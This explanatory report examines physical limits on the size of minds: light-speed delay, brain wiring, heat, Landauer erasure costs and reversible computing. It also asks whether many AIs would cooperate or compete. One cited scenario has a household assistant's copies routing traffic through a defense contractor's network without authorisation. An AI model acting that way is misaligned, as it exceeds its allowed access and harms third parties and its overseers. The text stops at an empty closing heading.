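# Physical limits on the size of minds, and whether populations of AIs would cooperate or compete

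## What do "one mind" and "many minds" mean?

Physics limits every system that processes information. Signals travel no faster than light, computation gives off heat, and any region of space can hold only a limited amount of matter and energy. For more than thirty years, people interested in the far future of artificial intelligence have asked whether, under these limits, intelligence would gather into one enormous mind or spread over a population of smaller ones, and whether the members of such a population would work together or fight over shared resources.

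The builders of a planet-sized computer could run it as a single mind, with every part feeding one train of thought and one set of decisions. They could also divide the same hardware among billions of separate minds, each with its own memory and affairs. The computer would have enough storage for either. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) estimated that a human mind fits into fewer than 10^15 bits, and a city of a million people, with bodies and surroundings, into 10^24. At Moravec's density of one bit per hundred atoms, the Earth's roughly 10^50 atoms would hold about 10^24 such cities.

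In this report, a mind is any system that combines information and acts on it as a unit, whether or not it is conscious. For a planet-sized machine, the main obstacle to doing this is communication between its parts. Latency is the time a signal takes to get from one part of a system to another, and bandwidth is the amount of information a link can carry per second. A truck full of hard drives, for example, has very high bandwidth but also very high latency. Engineers can increase bandwidth by adding channels, but the speed of light sets a minimum latency over any given distance.

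How much a given latency matters depends on the processing step, the time a system needs for one basic operation: a tick of a chip's clock, or about a thousandth of a second for a nerve cell. Moravec pointed out that as thought speeds up, fixed places seem to move farther apart, because more thinking happens while a message is on its way. Light would need about 0.13 seconds to go around the Earth. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that would feel like a day and a half. (Keith Henson, an early member of the circle that first debated these questions, gives three days for the same round trip in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, about double what the distance implies.)

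The history of the question is short and mostly informal. Moravec's 1992 essay described a universe turned into computing machinery, where programs and uploaded human minds trade their work for memory and computing cycles, and those that earn too little shrink away or merge with others. Moravec (1995), in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, described these traders growing to planetary size and expected some boundaries between them to last, partly because of distance. Around the same time, members of the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, were discussing "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet. Robert Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, says the idea most probably came from Perry Metzger, a member of the list. A rival account, which Bradbury (1999) disputed in *Re: Meme trace*, traces it to Henson's scheme for turning Jupiter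 into hardware that would run many versions of Henson, rather than a single giant brain. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, objected that a Jupiter brain would melt before it could use a star's full output, and preferred nested shells of computers around the star, which run cooler but have longer delays. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, then analysed the physics at length. In December 2025, a talk at the Post-AGI workshop in San Diego connected this physics to the theory of cooperation. It proposed that AIs able to copy themselves and exchange thoughts directly might cooperate far better than people do, and might fuse into "super-minds" whose size and speed would be limited by the speed of light.

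### Three tests of "one"

Nobody usually has to ask how many minds a person has, because a person's memory, reactions and aims all sit in one skull. In other systems they can come apart. At least three things might lead someone to call a system "one":

- Shared memory: what any part learns, the other parts can use.
- Joint timing: the parts exchange results quickly enough to settle on one course of action before they have to act.
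- Shared goals: the parts try to bring about the same outcomes.

Here is roughly how four familiar systems do on each.

| System | Shared memory | Joint timing | Shared goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human brain | Mostly | Yes, within a few tenths of a second | Mostly |
| A thousand copies of one AI model on separate tasks | Only what they knew at the start | No | Yes, at the start |
| A company | In part, through records and meetings | Slow | Officially, though employees have their own |
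| An ant colony | Very little, apart from scent trails | No, each ant reacts to what is near it | Largely |

Even the brain is a less clear case of one mind than it seems. Sandberg describes fast, low-level systems that handle most perception and movement, and slower, higher-level systems that regulate them. The conscious mind then takes credit for actions that began several hundred milliseconds before it was aware of them. It still feels unitary even after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain. I take this as a reason to distrust the feeling of unity as a test for one mind.

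Copies of an AI have no good human parallel. A copy is a second running instance that starts with the same goals and knowledge and may later diverge. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. Working with several other companies' AIs, the copies end up routing traffic through a defense contractor's network. There are eighteen culprits if we count by memory, since each copy has its own task and its own record of events, but there may be only one if we count by goals.

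Arbel and colleagues favor using goals as the criterion, because a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever was pursuing the outcome. They propose companies that humans own and AIs run. The AIs in charge would have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that want the same things, because others might waste the company's money and computing power. Companies that chose badly would go broke, so over time, they argue, each surviving company would behave like a single agent. This prediction is based on incentives, and embezzlement and feuds between departments in ordinary companies suggest that the pressure toward unity can be fairly weak.

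The way developers train AI systems can also pull the tests apart. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes a setup in which Claude and GPT, models from rival companies, take turns writing while training rewards them as if they were one player. They share a conversation and a reward but no internal machinery. In another setup, two runs of a single GPT model work on different parts of a math problem, and each earns its reward only if the combined effort succeeds. Here the model is the same and the working memory is separate. Neither common origin nor common memory seems necessary for a common incentive. (Whether a system ends up with the goal its training rewarded is a further question.)

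Biologists have a similar problem with ant colonies. *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems*, a 2021 essay, notes that the usual criteria for a biological individual, such as a unit that reproduces or a body inside a membrane, don't give useful answers for colonies. It instead treats individuality as a matter of degree, which can be gauged by what information the parts are willing to share. Two closely integrated subsystems might exchange information that affects their own security, while a more loosely attached one might receive only information like the weather forecast.

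Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as one AI either. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six coherent candidates for an AI's "self", including the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a single running instance, the whole collective of instances, and a character that many instances can display. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) separates an AI's identity from the number of its running copies, so one identity can have many realizations. This disagreement matters less for cooperation and conflict than it might seem, because one can count the running systems and the distinct sets of goals separately.

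### Singletons and multipolar worlds

A third thing to count is who has the final say. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge would qualify. So would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, provided no independent space colony was within reach.

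A singleton can consist of many minds rather than one giant mind. Bostrom writes that it "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It might not even need a government. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count the values and their holders together as a singleton.

A multipolar world is one in which several independent AIs or groups hold comparable power. The undated essay *Paths to singleton* describes humanity's present situation as multipolar and potentially unstable. It also assumes that agents with the same utility function (a complete ranking of outcomes from worst to best) will coordinate so well that one can treat them as a single agent. This simplification is convenient, but whether such agents would coordinate that well should remain an open question,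 because two agents can want exactly the same thing and still get in each other's way, for instance when news from one reaches the other too late.

You therefore can't tell from the number of minds whether a world has a singleton or is multipolar, since a trillion minds could live under one singleton and two very large minds could make a multipolar world.

### What separate goals change

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, shows why the number of goal sets matters so much. Suppose two AIs, A and B, meet once and never again. Each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to put its resources into trade or into weapons. The payoffs might be hours of computing time, with A's listed first:

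| | B trades | B arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trades | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B trades, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by trading. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by trading. Arming is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both arm and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. *Paths to singleton* raises this possibility for advanced AIs: all of them would be better off only trading, but the first to retool for conflict gains a large advantage. (Repeated meetings can change the calculation.)

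Now suppose A and B are copies that care only about their combined total. Mutual trade is then worth 6 to each, one-sided arming 5, and mutual arming 2. Each does better by trading whatever the other does, so the dilemma is gone, even though there are still two minds and the table of hours is the same.

This works only if the copies want the same outcome. Two copies that each want computing time *for themselves* describe their goals in the same words but want different outcomes, so they still face the original dilemma.

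An interaction is zero-sum when one side's gain is always the other's loss, as when two AIs divide a fixed six hours of computing time. It is positive-sum when the parties can raise the total, so everyone can gain. The dilemma above is positive-sum because the total ranges from 2 to 6 depending on what the players do, but two self-interested players end up with a total of 2. So AIs that could gain from cooperating would not necessarily do so.

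### The argument and its weak points

According to the argument that connects physics to conflict, physics limits how large a mind can grow before its parts can no longer stay synchronized. Matter and energy beyond that size go to other minds, which have their own interests and therefore their own reasons to cooperate or fight.

*An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems* develops the first half in more detail. The world keeps changing, so an advanced AI has to keep learning, and some of what it must learn is available only locally. Sending local data to a center takes time, so different parts of the system know different things at any given moment. The author expects these differences to grow into something like separate individuals, but calls this a sketch and grants that a distributed system might be coupled tightly enough to count as a "singleton". The author also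 suspects people underestimate how quickly a difference in information becomes a difference in goals. The argument seems to me to depend on this last claim, which the essay supports with intuition rather than measurement.

Each step of the larger argument can fail. Minds with different goals may gain more from trade than from war, or may live under an authority that keeps the peace. Many minds may share one set of goals, as copies do at the start. A mind that has reached its maximum useful size could leave the remaining matter idle or turn it into simple tools, without creating rivals. The limit on size may also be looser than it sounds. Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at ordinary human speed could stretch across about 30,000 kilometers, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before signal delays began to slow it down.

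## How does signal delay limit the size of a mind?

To compare a system's latency with its processing step, Sandberg uses a delay ratio, S:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × duration of one processing step)

Length divided by speed is the time a signal needs to cross the system, so S is the number of steps that pass during one crossing. If S is well below 1, a signal crosses before the next step begins, and distance hardly matters. If S is 1,000, the information each part receives from the far side is 1,000 steps old. Whether that is a problem depends on the task. Sandberg notes that a minute's delay is fine for an email but makes a frame of video useless.

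S is the time a signal takes to cross a system divided by the time the system takes for one processing step. For the human brain, Sandberg assumes a length of 0.1 meters, signals at 100 meters per second and steps of a millisecond, so S is 1. Microprocessors in 1999 had an S between 0.001 and 0.01. Sandberg's figure for the internet, about 3, looks too low. With millisecond steps, it fits a network 1,000 kilometers wide, but the intercontinental delays Sandberg quotes, hundreds of milliseconds, would put S in the hundreds.

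The ratio becomes a size limit once we decide how large an S the system can tolerate. In a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg works out the case of a ball of radius R that uses light for its signals and needs S to stay near 1. The ball is 2R across, so light takes 2R/c to cross it, where c is the speed of light. That has to fit into one step of duration t:

2R/c < t, so R < tc/2

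If one part sends a request and has to wait for the reply, the signal covers the distance twice and the limit halves to R < tc/4. These limits assume the worst case, where the parts are on opposite edges. Two points picked at random inside the ball are on average 36R/35 apart, about half the full width, so a machine whose most frequently communicating parts are close together has shorter typical delays than the formula suggests.

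The table applies this to four systems. All of them use light except the brain, which uses nerve signals.

| System | Width | One crossing | Question and answer | S with 1-millisecond steps | S with 1-nanosecond steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop-sized computer | 30 cm | 1 nanosecond | 2 nanoseconds | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Human brain | 10 cm | 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds | 1 | 1 million |
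| Planet | 12,000 km | 0.04 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 40 | 40 million |
| Shell at Earth's distance from the Sun | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The crossing time is also the shortest step a system can take while keeping S at 1. The planet can take 25 steps per second, and the shell can take three or four per hour. Sandberg gives a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) as roughly the shortest time in which molecules can switch without breaking their bonds. A tightly synchronized system with steps that short would have a radius of about 0.15 micrometers, smaller than most bacteria.

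The December 2025 talk in San Diego gave looser figures of one thought every few minutes for a mind the size of a Dyson sphere (a shell of machinery that captures a star's whole output), and seconds per thought for one the size of the Earth. Light takes a few minutes to cross a shell at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, so the first figure is right for a shell that size if each thought takes a single crossing. But light crosses the Earth in 0.04 seconds, so a one-second thought would involve about 25 crossings. That is plausible, since human thoughts also take many neural steps. If the shell's thoughts also needed 25 crossings, however, a shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would have one about every seven hours.

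### How wide could a human-speed mind be?

Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind could stretch across 30,000 kilometers, the distance light covers in a tenth of a second. He bases this on the time the whole brain takes to act, which is a tenth of a second or more, rather than the milliseconds in which a single neuron works.

This allows for only one crossing per act. If a decision takes time T and needs n crossings in sequence, the mind can be at most cT/n wide. For a decision that takes a tenth of a second and needs one signal each way, the limit is 15,000 kilometers, a little more than the diameter of the Earth. With a hundred crossings, one per millisecond, the limit is 300 kilometers. Going from one crossing to a hundred therefore shrinks the limit a hundredfold, and nobody knows how many crossings an artificial mind would need.

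Sendall (2025) reaches a similar scale in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, using theories that require a conscious system's parts to influence one another, in both directions, within a limited time. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, Sendall puts the ceiling at roughly 10^7 to 10^8 meters, the distance light travels in that time. But because signals must make a round trip, the parts could be only half that far apart, about 15,000 to 75,000 kilometers. By either estimate, a mind that thinks at human speed and doesn't need much back-and-forth between its parts could be as large as a planet.

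### Speeding a mind up makes the world larger

Electronic minds might run much faster than human ones, and the size limit would shrink in proportion to the increase in speed. By Sandberg's one-crossing estimate, a mind a million times faster than a human one would have to fit within 30 meters, and one a billion times faster within 3 centimeters.

As Moravec pointed out, everything outside a faster mind would also seem farther away. At a million times human speed, light would travel about 300 meters per subjective second, roughly the speed of a jetliner, and would seem to take a day and a half to circle the Earth. At a billion times human speed, it would travel 30 centimeters per subjective second, slower than a walk, and the same trip would seem to take more than four years. A gigabit connection would deliver only a thousand bits per subjective second to a mind running a million times faster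 than a human's, so that mind would do better to keep its own copy of anything it often needed.

Such minds might drift apart, as human cultures did when news took months to cross a continent. People invented words and customs faster than they could pass them on, and languages split. The telegraph and later technologies cut the delay to a fraction of a second, and cultures began to converge. If everyone on Earth thought a million times faster, messages would again seem to take about as long as letters. At a billion times faster, they would seem slower than in any ancient empire, and new ideas might accumulate locally much faster than they could spread.

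The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion assumes that minds run that fast all the time. A mind can wait for a reply, or slow down while it waits. Fast thinking also doesn't imply impatience, especially in a mind that expects to live for a very long time. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* rejects the related claim that fast civilizations would lose interest in the outside world. It argues that a civilization as a whole could work at a comfortable pace even if the universe seemed frozen to its individual members.

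Slower operation can also let a mind do more total work. If each step of a tightly synchronized mind takes ten times longer, the mind can be ten times wider and hold a thousand times as many components. Each component works at a tenth of the speed, but together they perform a hundred times as many steps per second. This leaves out heat, which also favors slow operation in large machines. Delay therefore makes designers choose between a small mind that reacts quickly and a large one that does more work but takes longer to respond, rather than setting a single maximum size.

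### What large brains do about delay

Brains offer some evidence, since they vary greatly in size but consist of similar cells. An elephant's brain is about five million times as large as a honeybee's, and according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it.

An axon, the long fiber that carries a nerve cell's output, conducts faster if it is thicker, so a large brain could in principle use thicker axons to make up for the greater distance. In *The corpus callosum in primates*, Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015) measured the axons that link the two hemispheres in 14 primate species, including humans. They estimated that, depending on the species, a signal takes 3 to 9 milliseconds to cross along the fastest axons and 11 to 38 milliseconds along typical ones.

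Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, refitted these data after a published correction. Brain mass varied 148-fold across the sample, while the typical crossing time rose about 3.4-fold. If all the brains had the same shape and equally fast axons, crossing time would have risen by the cube root of 148, or more than fivefold. Larger brains seem to offset some of the added delay but not all of it, although the fit is only descriptive and does not correct for shared ancestry.

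The measurements also suggest that 1 is a low estimate of S for the human brain. *Time is of the essence* (Ringo et al., 1994) puts the one-way delay between the human temporal lobes at over 25 milliseconds for an average-sized fiber, which makes S about 25 if each step takes a millisecond. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* uses longer steps, because neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, and gets an S between 0.1 and 10.

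Energy use is one reason large brains don't just grow thicker axons. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster, according to Scientific American. Axons with myelin, a fatty insulation, gain more speed from extra width, but they need more room. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* reports that in humans, the fibers between neighboring areas are thinner and have less myelin than those on long routes. So the brain seems to use extra energy and space for speed mainly where distances are long.

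Larger primate brains mostly add a few thick axons and leave the rest thin. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* found axons up to 9 micrometers wide in a human brain and 6.5 in a macaque's, but most axons have similar widths in large and small species. *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* found a slight increase in width from macaques to chimpanzees and none from chimpanzees to humans, whose brains are about three times as large. Apparently no single law holds for all mammals. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* estimates that in rodents the average cross-sectional area of axons about doubles with every tenfold increase in cortical neurons, which makes the axons roughly 1.4 times as wide.

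The other reason is that wiring takes up space. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about 11% of the brain in mice, 27% in macaques and 40 to 41% in chimpanzees and humans, according to *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that if the axons between the hemispheres grew thick and numerous enough to keep both delay and connectivity constant, they would push the hemispheres apart and cancel the benefit. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, argue that the brain even separates this wiring from the gray matter, which holds the cell bodies, to keep delays short.

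Large brains mostly keep urgent work local. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse, too many to connect equally well, so its brain groups neurons with similar jobs into dense modules with few long links between them. Ringo and colleagues proposed that delay also explains why the two hemispheres specialize. One trip across might be tolerable, but a computation that passes signals back and forth until it reaches an answer would be too slow. Putting all the neurons for such a task on one side would be faster. They predicted strong specialization in elephants and whales as well.

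Later evidence fits this idea. Scans of 11 primate species in *Corpus Callosum Size* show that in larger brains, the fiber bundle between the hemispheres is smaller relative to the cortex it connects, and that humans have the smallest bundle of any primate relative to brain size. In *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues compared people and found that larger brains favor connections within hemispheres over those between them, regardless of sex.

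But these findings are about wiring, and long wires take up space and use energy as well as adding delay, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is due to delay. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* adds that nobody has yet comprehensively studied how functions divide between the hemispheres across primates. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, interviewed by Scientific American, expects diminishing returns from larger brains rather than a hard limit. That is consistent with elephants, which are slower than bees in some ways but still behave as single animals.

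### Fast parts in a slow whole

The main proposed solution to signal delay is to extend the brain's hierarchy, in which slower systems regulate fast, low-level ones. Each small module would stay internally synchronized, and Sandberg conjectures that having more layers than the brain could support much larger minds without losing high-level unity. The top layer would be slow, but this might do little harm because most of the work would happen in the lower layers.

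A few layers can span enormous distances. Suppose each layer is a thousand times wider than the one below it and takes steps a thousand times longer. The bottom layer is made of boxes 30 centimeters wide with nanosecond steps. The second is 300 meters wide with microsecond steps, and the third is 300 kilometers wide with millisecond steps. The fourth, with one-second steps, reaches most of the way to the Moon, and the fifth is as wide as the shell at Earth's distance from the Sun. S is about 1 at every level.

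The difficulty is that each box at the bottom takes a trillion steps during one 17-minute step of the top layer. If the boxes ran human-like thought a million times faster than people do, each would get through 32 years of thinking in those 17 minutes. The top layer could set general aims and divide up resources, but it could not take part in anything quick. It would also have to work from summaries, since the links could not carry everything the boxes had done. Two distant modules might each commit the same spare energy before either received the other's plan. The top layer could only resolve the conflict afterward, or set aside separate reserves in advance.

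A layered system can therefore share goals and make slow plans together, but its parts can't act in sync on anything urgent. The human brain shows that this arrangement works when S is between 1 and a few dozen. That is weak evidence about an S of a trillion, where the layers would be less like parts of a brain than like a government and its distant provinces. How well the system would work probably depends on the task. A 17-minute delay would matter little in planning the use of a star's energy over the next century, but the system would fail in a fight that required all its parts to respond together within a second.

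### Is there a maximum size for a conscious moment?

A layered mind might act with some unity without having one unified experience. Bennett argues that a single conscious moment has a maximum diameter.

The argument assumes that an experience has ingredients, such as a sight, a feeling and a thought, and that each corresponds to a physical fact about some part of the system. The brain binds these ingredients within a window, θ, of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Bennett contrasts two possible requirements, named after ways of playing notes. Under "Arpeggio", each ingredient only has to occur at some point during the window. Under "Chord", all of them must be present at the same instant, and the parts that carry them must also exchange round-trip signals within the window.

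Chord leads to a size limit in a few steps. If a round trip between two parts fits into θ, then the trip in at least one direction takes no more than θ/2. If signals travel no faster than v, the two parts are at most vθ/2 apart. Now let h be the largest number of such links needed to get from any part to any other. The diameter D of the whole then satisfies

D ≤ h × vθ/2

(Bennett writes h/2 as κ.) If every part has to exchange signals directly with every other, h is 1. If they all communicate through a central hub, h is 2 and the limit doubles. With a window of 20 milliseconds and signals at 10 meters per second, the limit is 10 centimeters without a hub and 20 centimeters with one. A human brain, about 15 centimeters across, would be within the limit only with a hub. With a 50-millisecond window, it would be within the limit either way. With light signals and a window of a tenth of a second,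 the limits are 15,000 kilometers without a hub and 30,000 with one, the same as those calculated from the simple crossing times.

A long chain of parts loosens the limit. With a hundred links, D can be 50 times vθ. But no signal can get from one end to the other within the window, so it isn't clear why both ends should belong to the same moment. The formula gives a firm maximum only if we also know which parts have to exchange signals.

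Bennett argues that a larger system could have a longer moment only if the ingredients of that moment last long enough. A pattern of activity in the cortex persists for perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds, so an hour-long moment could not hold it together with the patterns that follow. Similarly, an ant moving at one centimeter per second needs 1,000 seconds to cross a colony ten meters wide, so millisecond events in the ants' nervous systems could not form a colony-wide moment. Scent trails can last for hours, which is long enough to avoid this size limit. Bennett still doubts that they could form a conscious moment, because it is unclear whether such statistical features of a colony exist at an instant in the way a firing pattern does.

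Bennett tested whether the limit would appear in a working mechanism by modeling 10 to 80 sites on a circle, with random delays added to their messages. The chance that every exchange finished in time fell sharply near the predicted diameter, with or without a hub. This supports the geometry, but Bennett counted a moment as unified only if the exchanges finished, so the model doesn't test whether consciousness works that way.

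The limit depends on assuming Chord. Bennett says it does not apply if consciousness requires neither simultaneous ingredients nor exchange within the window. The evidence for Chord comes from human brains. In some experiments, people consciously perceive a stimulus when distant brain areas briefly synchronize. During dreamless sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain produces a strong local response that fails to spread. Bennett grants that this evidence doesn't prove Chord. The sleep result suggests that consciousness needs communication between brain areas, which is only half of Chord, and provides little evidence about whether everything must be present at one instant.

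The simultaneity half has consequences for machines of any size. In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026), Bennett concludes that software on strictly sequential hardware cannot have any experience whose ingredients need two or more simultaneous contributors. Someone who finds that implausible has a reason to doubt Chord, and therefore the maximum diameter.

Bennett's limit also applies only to conscious unity. Beyond the maximum diameter, Bennett writes, "You get a bigger committee." A planet-sized committee could still pool its members' knowledge, agree on a plan and carry it out, which is enough to make it one mind if a mind doesn't have to be conscious.

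## How do energy, heat and matter limit the size of a mind?

A planet-sized mind could compensate for signal delay by thinking slowly, but it would still have to get rid of its heat. For a large solid machine, removing heat can be a much tighter limit than the speed of light.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Computers give off heat partly because they discard information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) uses a sum as its example: a computer that adds 2 and 2 keeps the 4, but not whether it came from 2 + 2 or from 1 + 3. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this loss has a minimum cost. At the level of atoms, the laws of physics preserve information, so a bit that disappears from a computer's memory has to end up somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can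 release:

heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one watt could power at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second.

Present chips use far more energy than this limit. Whitelam (2026), in *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission*, puts a simple logic operation at 10^4 to 10^6 kT, or roughly 14,000 to 1.4 million times the limit. A multiply-accumulate, the basic arithmetic step of a neural network, takes about a picojoule (10^-12 joules). The picojoule figure dates from 2014, but newer hardware is not far below it. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs 1.4 × 10^12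 operations per second per watt, which works out to 0.7 picojoules per operation.

One such operation erases more than one bit, though. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases between N and N log N bits. For the 16-bit numbers in the H100 figure, that is 16 to 64 bits, so the chip uses about 4 million to 15 million times the minimum energy.

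Much of the excess comes from the way chips represent and move information. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that each logic gate in an electronic computer moves millions of electrons. Moving data farther also takes more energy: *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit operation and 1,300 picojoules for an access to off-chip memory. Improving the same kind of transistor may not help much more, since *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum at around 0.1 picojoules per operation, and the H100 uses only seven times that.

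Laboratory experiments have come close to the Landauer limit, but only if we don't count the energy used by the cameras, amplifiers and processors that control the bit. Whitelam simulated a device that includes its own controls. It used 77 kT in total to erase a bit, about 110 times the limit, and failed roughly once in 600 tries. So computers could in principle use far less energy, probably with quite different hardware.

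### Why a large ball overheats

Whatever the source of the heat, it has to leave through the surface. Suppose a ball of radius R produces P watts in every cubic meter. Its volume is 4πR³/3, so it produces 4πR³P/3 watts altogether. In empty space it can lose heat only by radiation. Each square meter of a perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts, where σ, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, is 5.67 × 10^-8. The temperature holds steady when the two amounts are equal:

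4πR³P/3 = 4πR²σT⁴

R = 3σT⁴/P

A ball twice as wide produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface area, so it runs hotter. The formula gives the radius at which a ball reaches the highest temperature its parts can tolerate.

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* sets that temperature at 3,600 kelvins, above which molecular matter melts. The table adds two cooler cases. Quantum-dot logic is a proposed kind of circuit that represents bits by the positions of single electrons.

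| Material | Heat per cubic meter | Largest radius at 3,600 K | At 1,000 K | At 300 K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processors at 100 watts per cubic centimeter | 100 million watts | 29 cm | 1.7 mm | 0.014 mm |
| Quantum-dot logic at full speed | 61,787 watts | 460 m | 2.8 m | 2.2 cm |
| Matter with a human brain's power density | 14,300 watts | 2 km | 12 m | 10 cm |

The radii in the first column are very generous. Sandberg elsewhere puts the limit for molecular machinery at about 1,000 kelvins, and cites simulations in which molecular gears begin to fail at 600 to 1,000 kelvins. At room temperature, a ball of brain-like matter floating in space could be only slightly larger than an actual brain. The formula also assumes that heat moves easily from the middle to the surface, which gets harder as the ball grows.

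An Earth-sized ball at 3,600 kelvins could produce less than 5 watts per cubic meter, about one three-thousandth of a brain's power density. Most of it would have to be idle, used for storage, or extremely energy-efficient.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit also rises with temperature, and is 12 times as high at 3,600 kelvins as at 300. But each square meter of a machine's surface radiates about 20,000 times as much heat at the higher temperature. If two machines with the same surface area both worked at the Landauer limit, the hotter one could therefore erase about 1,700 times as many bits per second. High temperatures suit a machine with plenty of energy and little room, but one that has to make its energy last does better at low temperatures.

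### Coolant and radiators

Pumping a coolant through the machine lets it work at ordinary temperatures, but the pipes take up space. All the heat from inside any given depth has to pass through the layer above it, so layers nearer the surface need more room for pipes. If V(R) is the volume of processors within radius R, and each square meter of pipe carries X watts outward, then

V′(R) = 4πR² − PV(R)/X

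The first term is the whole area of the layer and the second is the part filled by pipes. In a large ball, pipes fill most of the space. The number of processors grows only in proportion to R², like the surface area, so their average density falls as 1/R.

With quantum-dot logic at full speed and pipes that carry 100,000 watts per square meter, a ball one kilometer in radius would hold about 20 million cubic meters of processors, half a percent of its volume. (The essay gives 7.7 million, but its formula yields 20 million.) That is far more than the 2.2-centimeter ball that could cool itself at room temperature, but the processors would be spread thinly through a much larger space, so signals between them would take longer.

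The coolant still has to release its heat somewhere. This machine would produce about 1.25 trillion watts, and its surface would have to be at about 1,150 kelvins to radiate that much. Radiators at room temperature would need around 2,700 square kilometers of surface, more than 200 times the ball's own, and would have to extend outside the ball. Earley (2020) explains in *Engines of Parsimony* that folding the surface or cutting channels into it doesn't help, because the heat must still cross the smallest convex surface that encloses the whole machine. Sandberg suggests a ring of radiator sails in orbit around a planet-sized computer, with pipes running down to it.

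### Computing without erasing

The other approach is to produce less heat. The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, so a machine that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. Landauer thought this impractical, since a record of every intermediate result would soon fill the memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague at IBM, showed how to avoid this problem with a method called reversible computing. The machine runs the calculation forward, copies the answer, then runs the calculation backward until the intermediate results are gone. The basic version takes twice as long, and Bennett later showed how to save much of that time by using somewhat more memory.

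Even when no information is erased, ordinary transistors waste energy by changing voltage abruptly. Adiabatic circuits, the usual hardware for reversible computing, change it gradually and return much of the energy to the power supply. The slower the change, the less heat each operation produces. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for such circuits, reports that speed trades against energy roughly one for one, and that reversible circuits need extra lines and steps to undo their intermediate results.

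If halving the speed halves the heat per operation, it cuts the heat per second to a quarter. Ten chips at a tenth of the speed would then do the same work as one full-speed chip and produce a tenth of the heat. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) says the heat from a reversible gate has no fundamental lower bound, and counts about a dozen programs that have made adiabatic test chips. The savings so far are modest. The Ice River chip, which the London company Vaire Computing tested in 2025, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

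At a tenth of full speed, each cubic meter of a very large machine gives off a hundredth of the heat, so by the cooling formula the ball can have a hundred times the radius and a million times the volume. Here is how slowing down affects the ball of quantum-dot logic at 3,600 kelvins, with no coolant.

| Speed of each part | Largest radius | Light crosses in | Total operations per second | Heat per operation |
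| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 460 m | 3 microseconds | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 46 km | 0.3 milliseconds | 100,000 | 1/10 |
| One hundredth | 4,600 km | 31 milliseconds | 10 billion | 1/100 |

(The last two columns are relative to the ball at full speed.)

The slower ball is less unified, however. Slowing down tenfold lets each tightly synchronized part be ten times wider, but the whole ball becomes a hundred times wider. It therefore contains a thousand times as many of these parts, and its delay ratio, the number of steps that pass while a signal crosses the ball once, is ten times higher.

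Earley derives the same scaling more rigorously. If the heat that can cross each square meter of surface is fixed, the total speed of an ordinary computer of radius R grows as R², because only a layer near the surface can be active. The total speed of a reversible computer grows as R^2.5. Increasing the radius a hundredfold therefore makes an ordinary computer 10,000 times faster and a reversible one 100,000 times faster.

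### Why slow parts find it hard to stay in step

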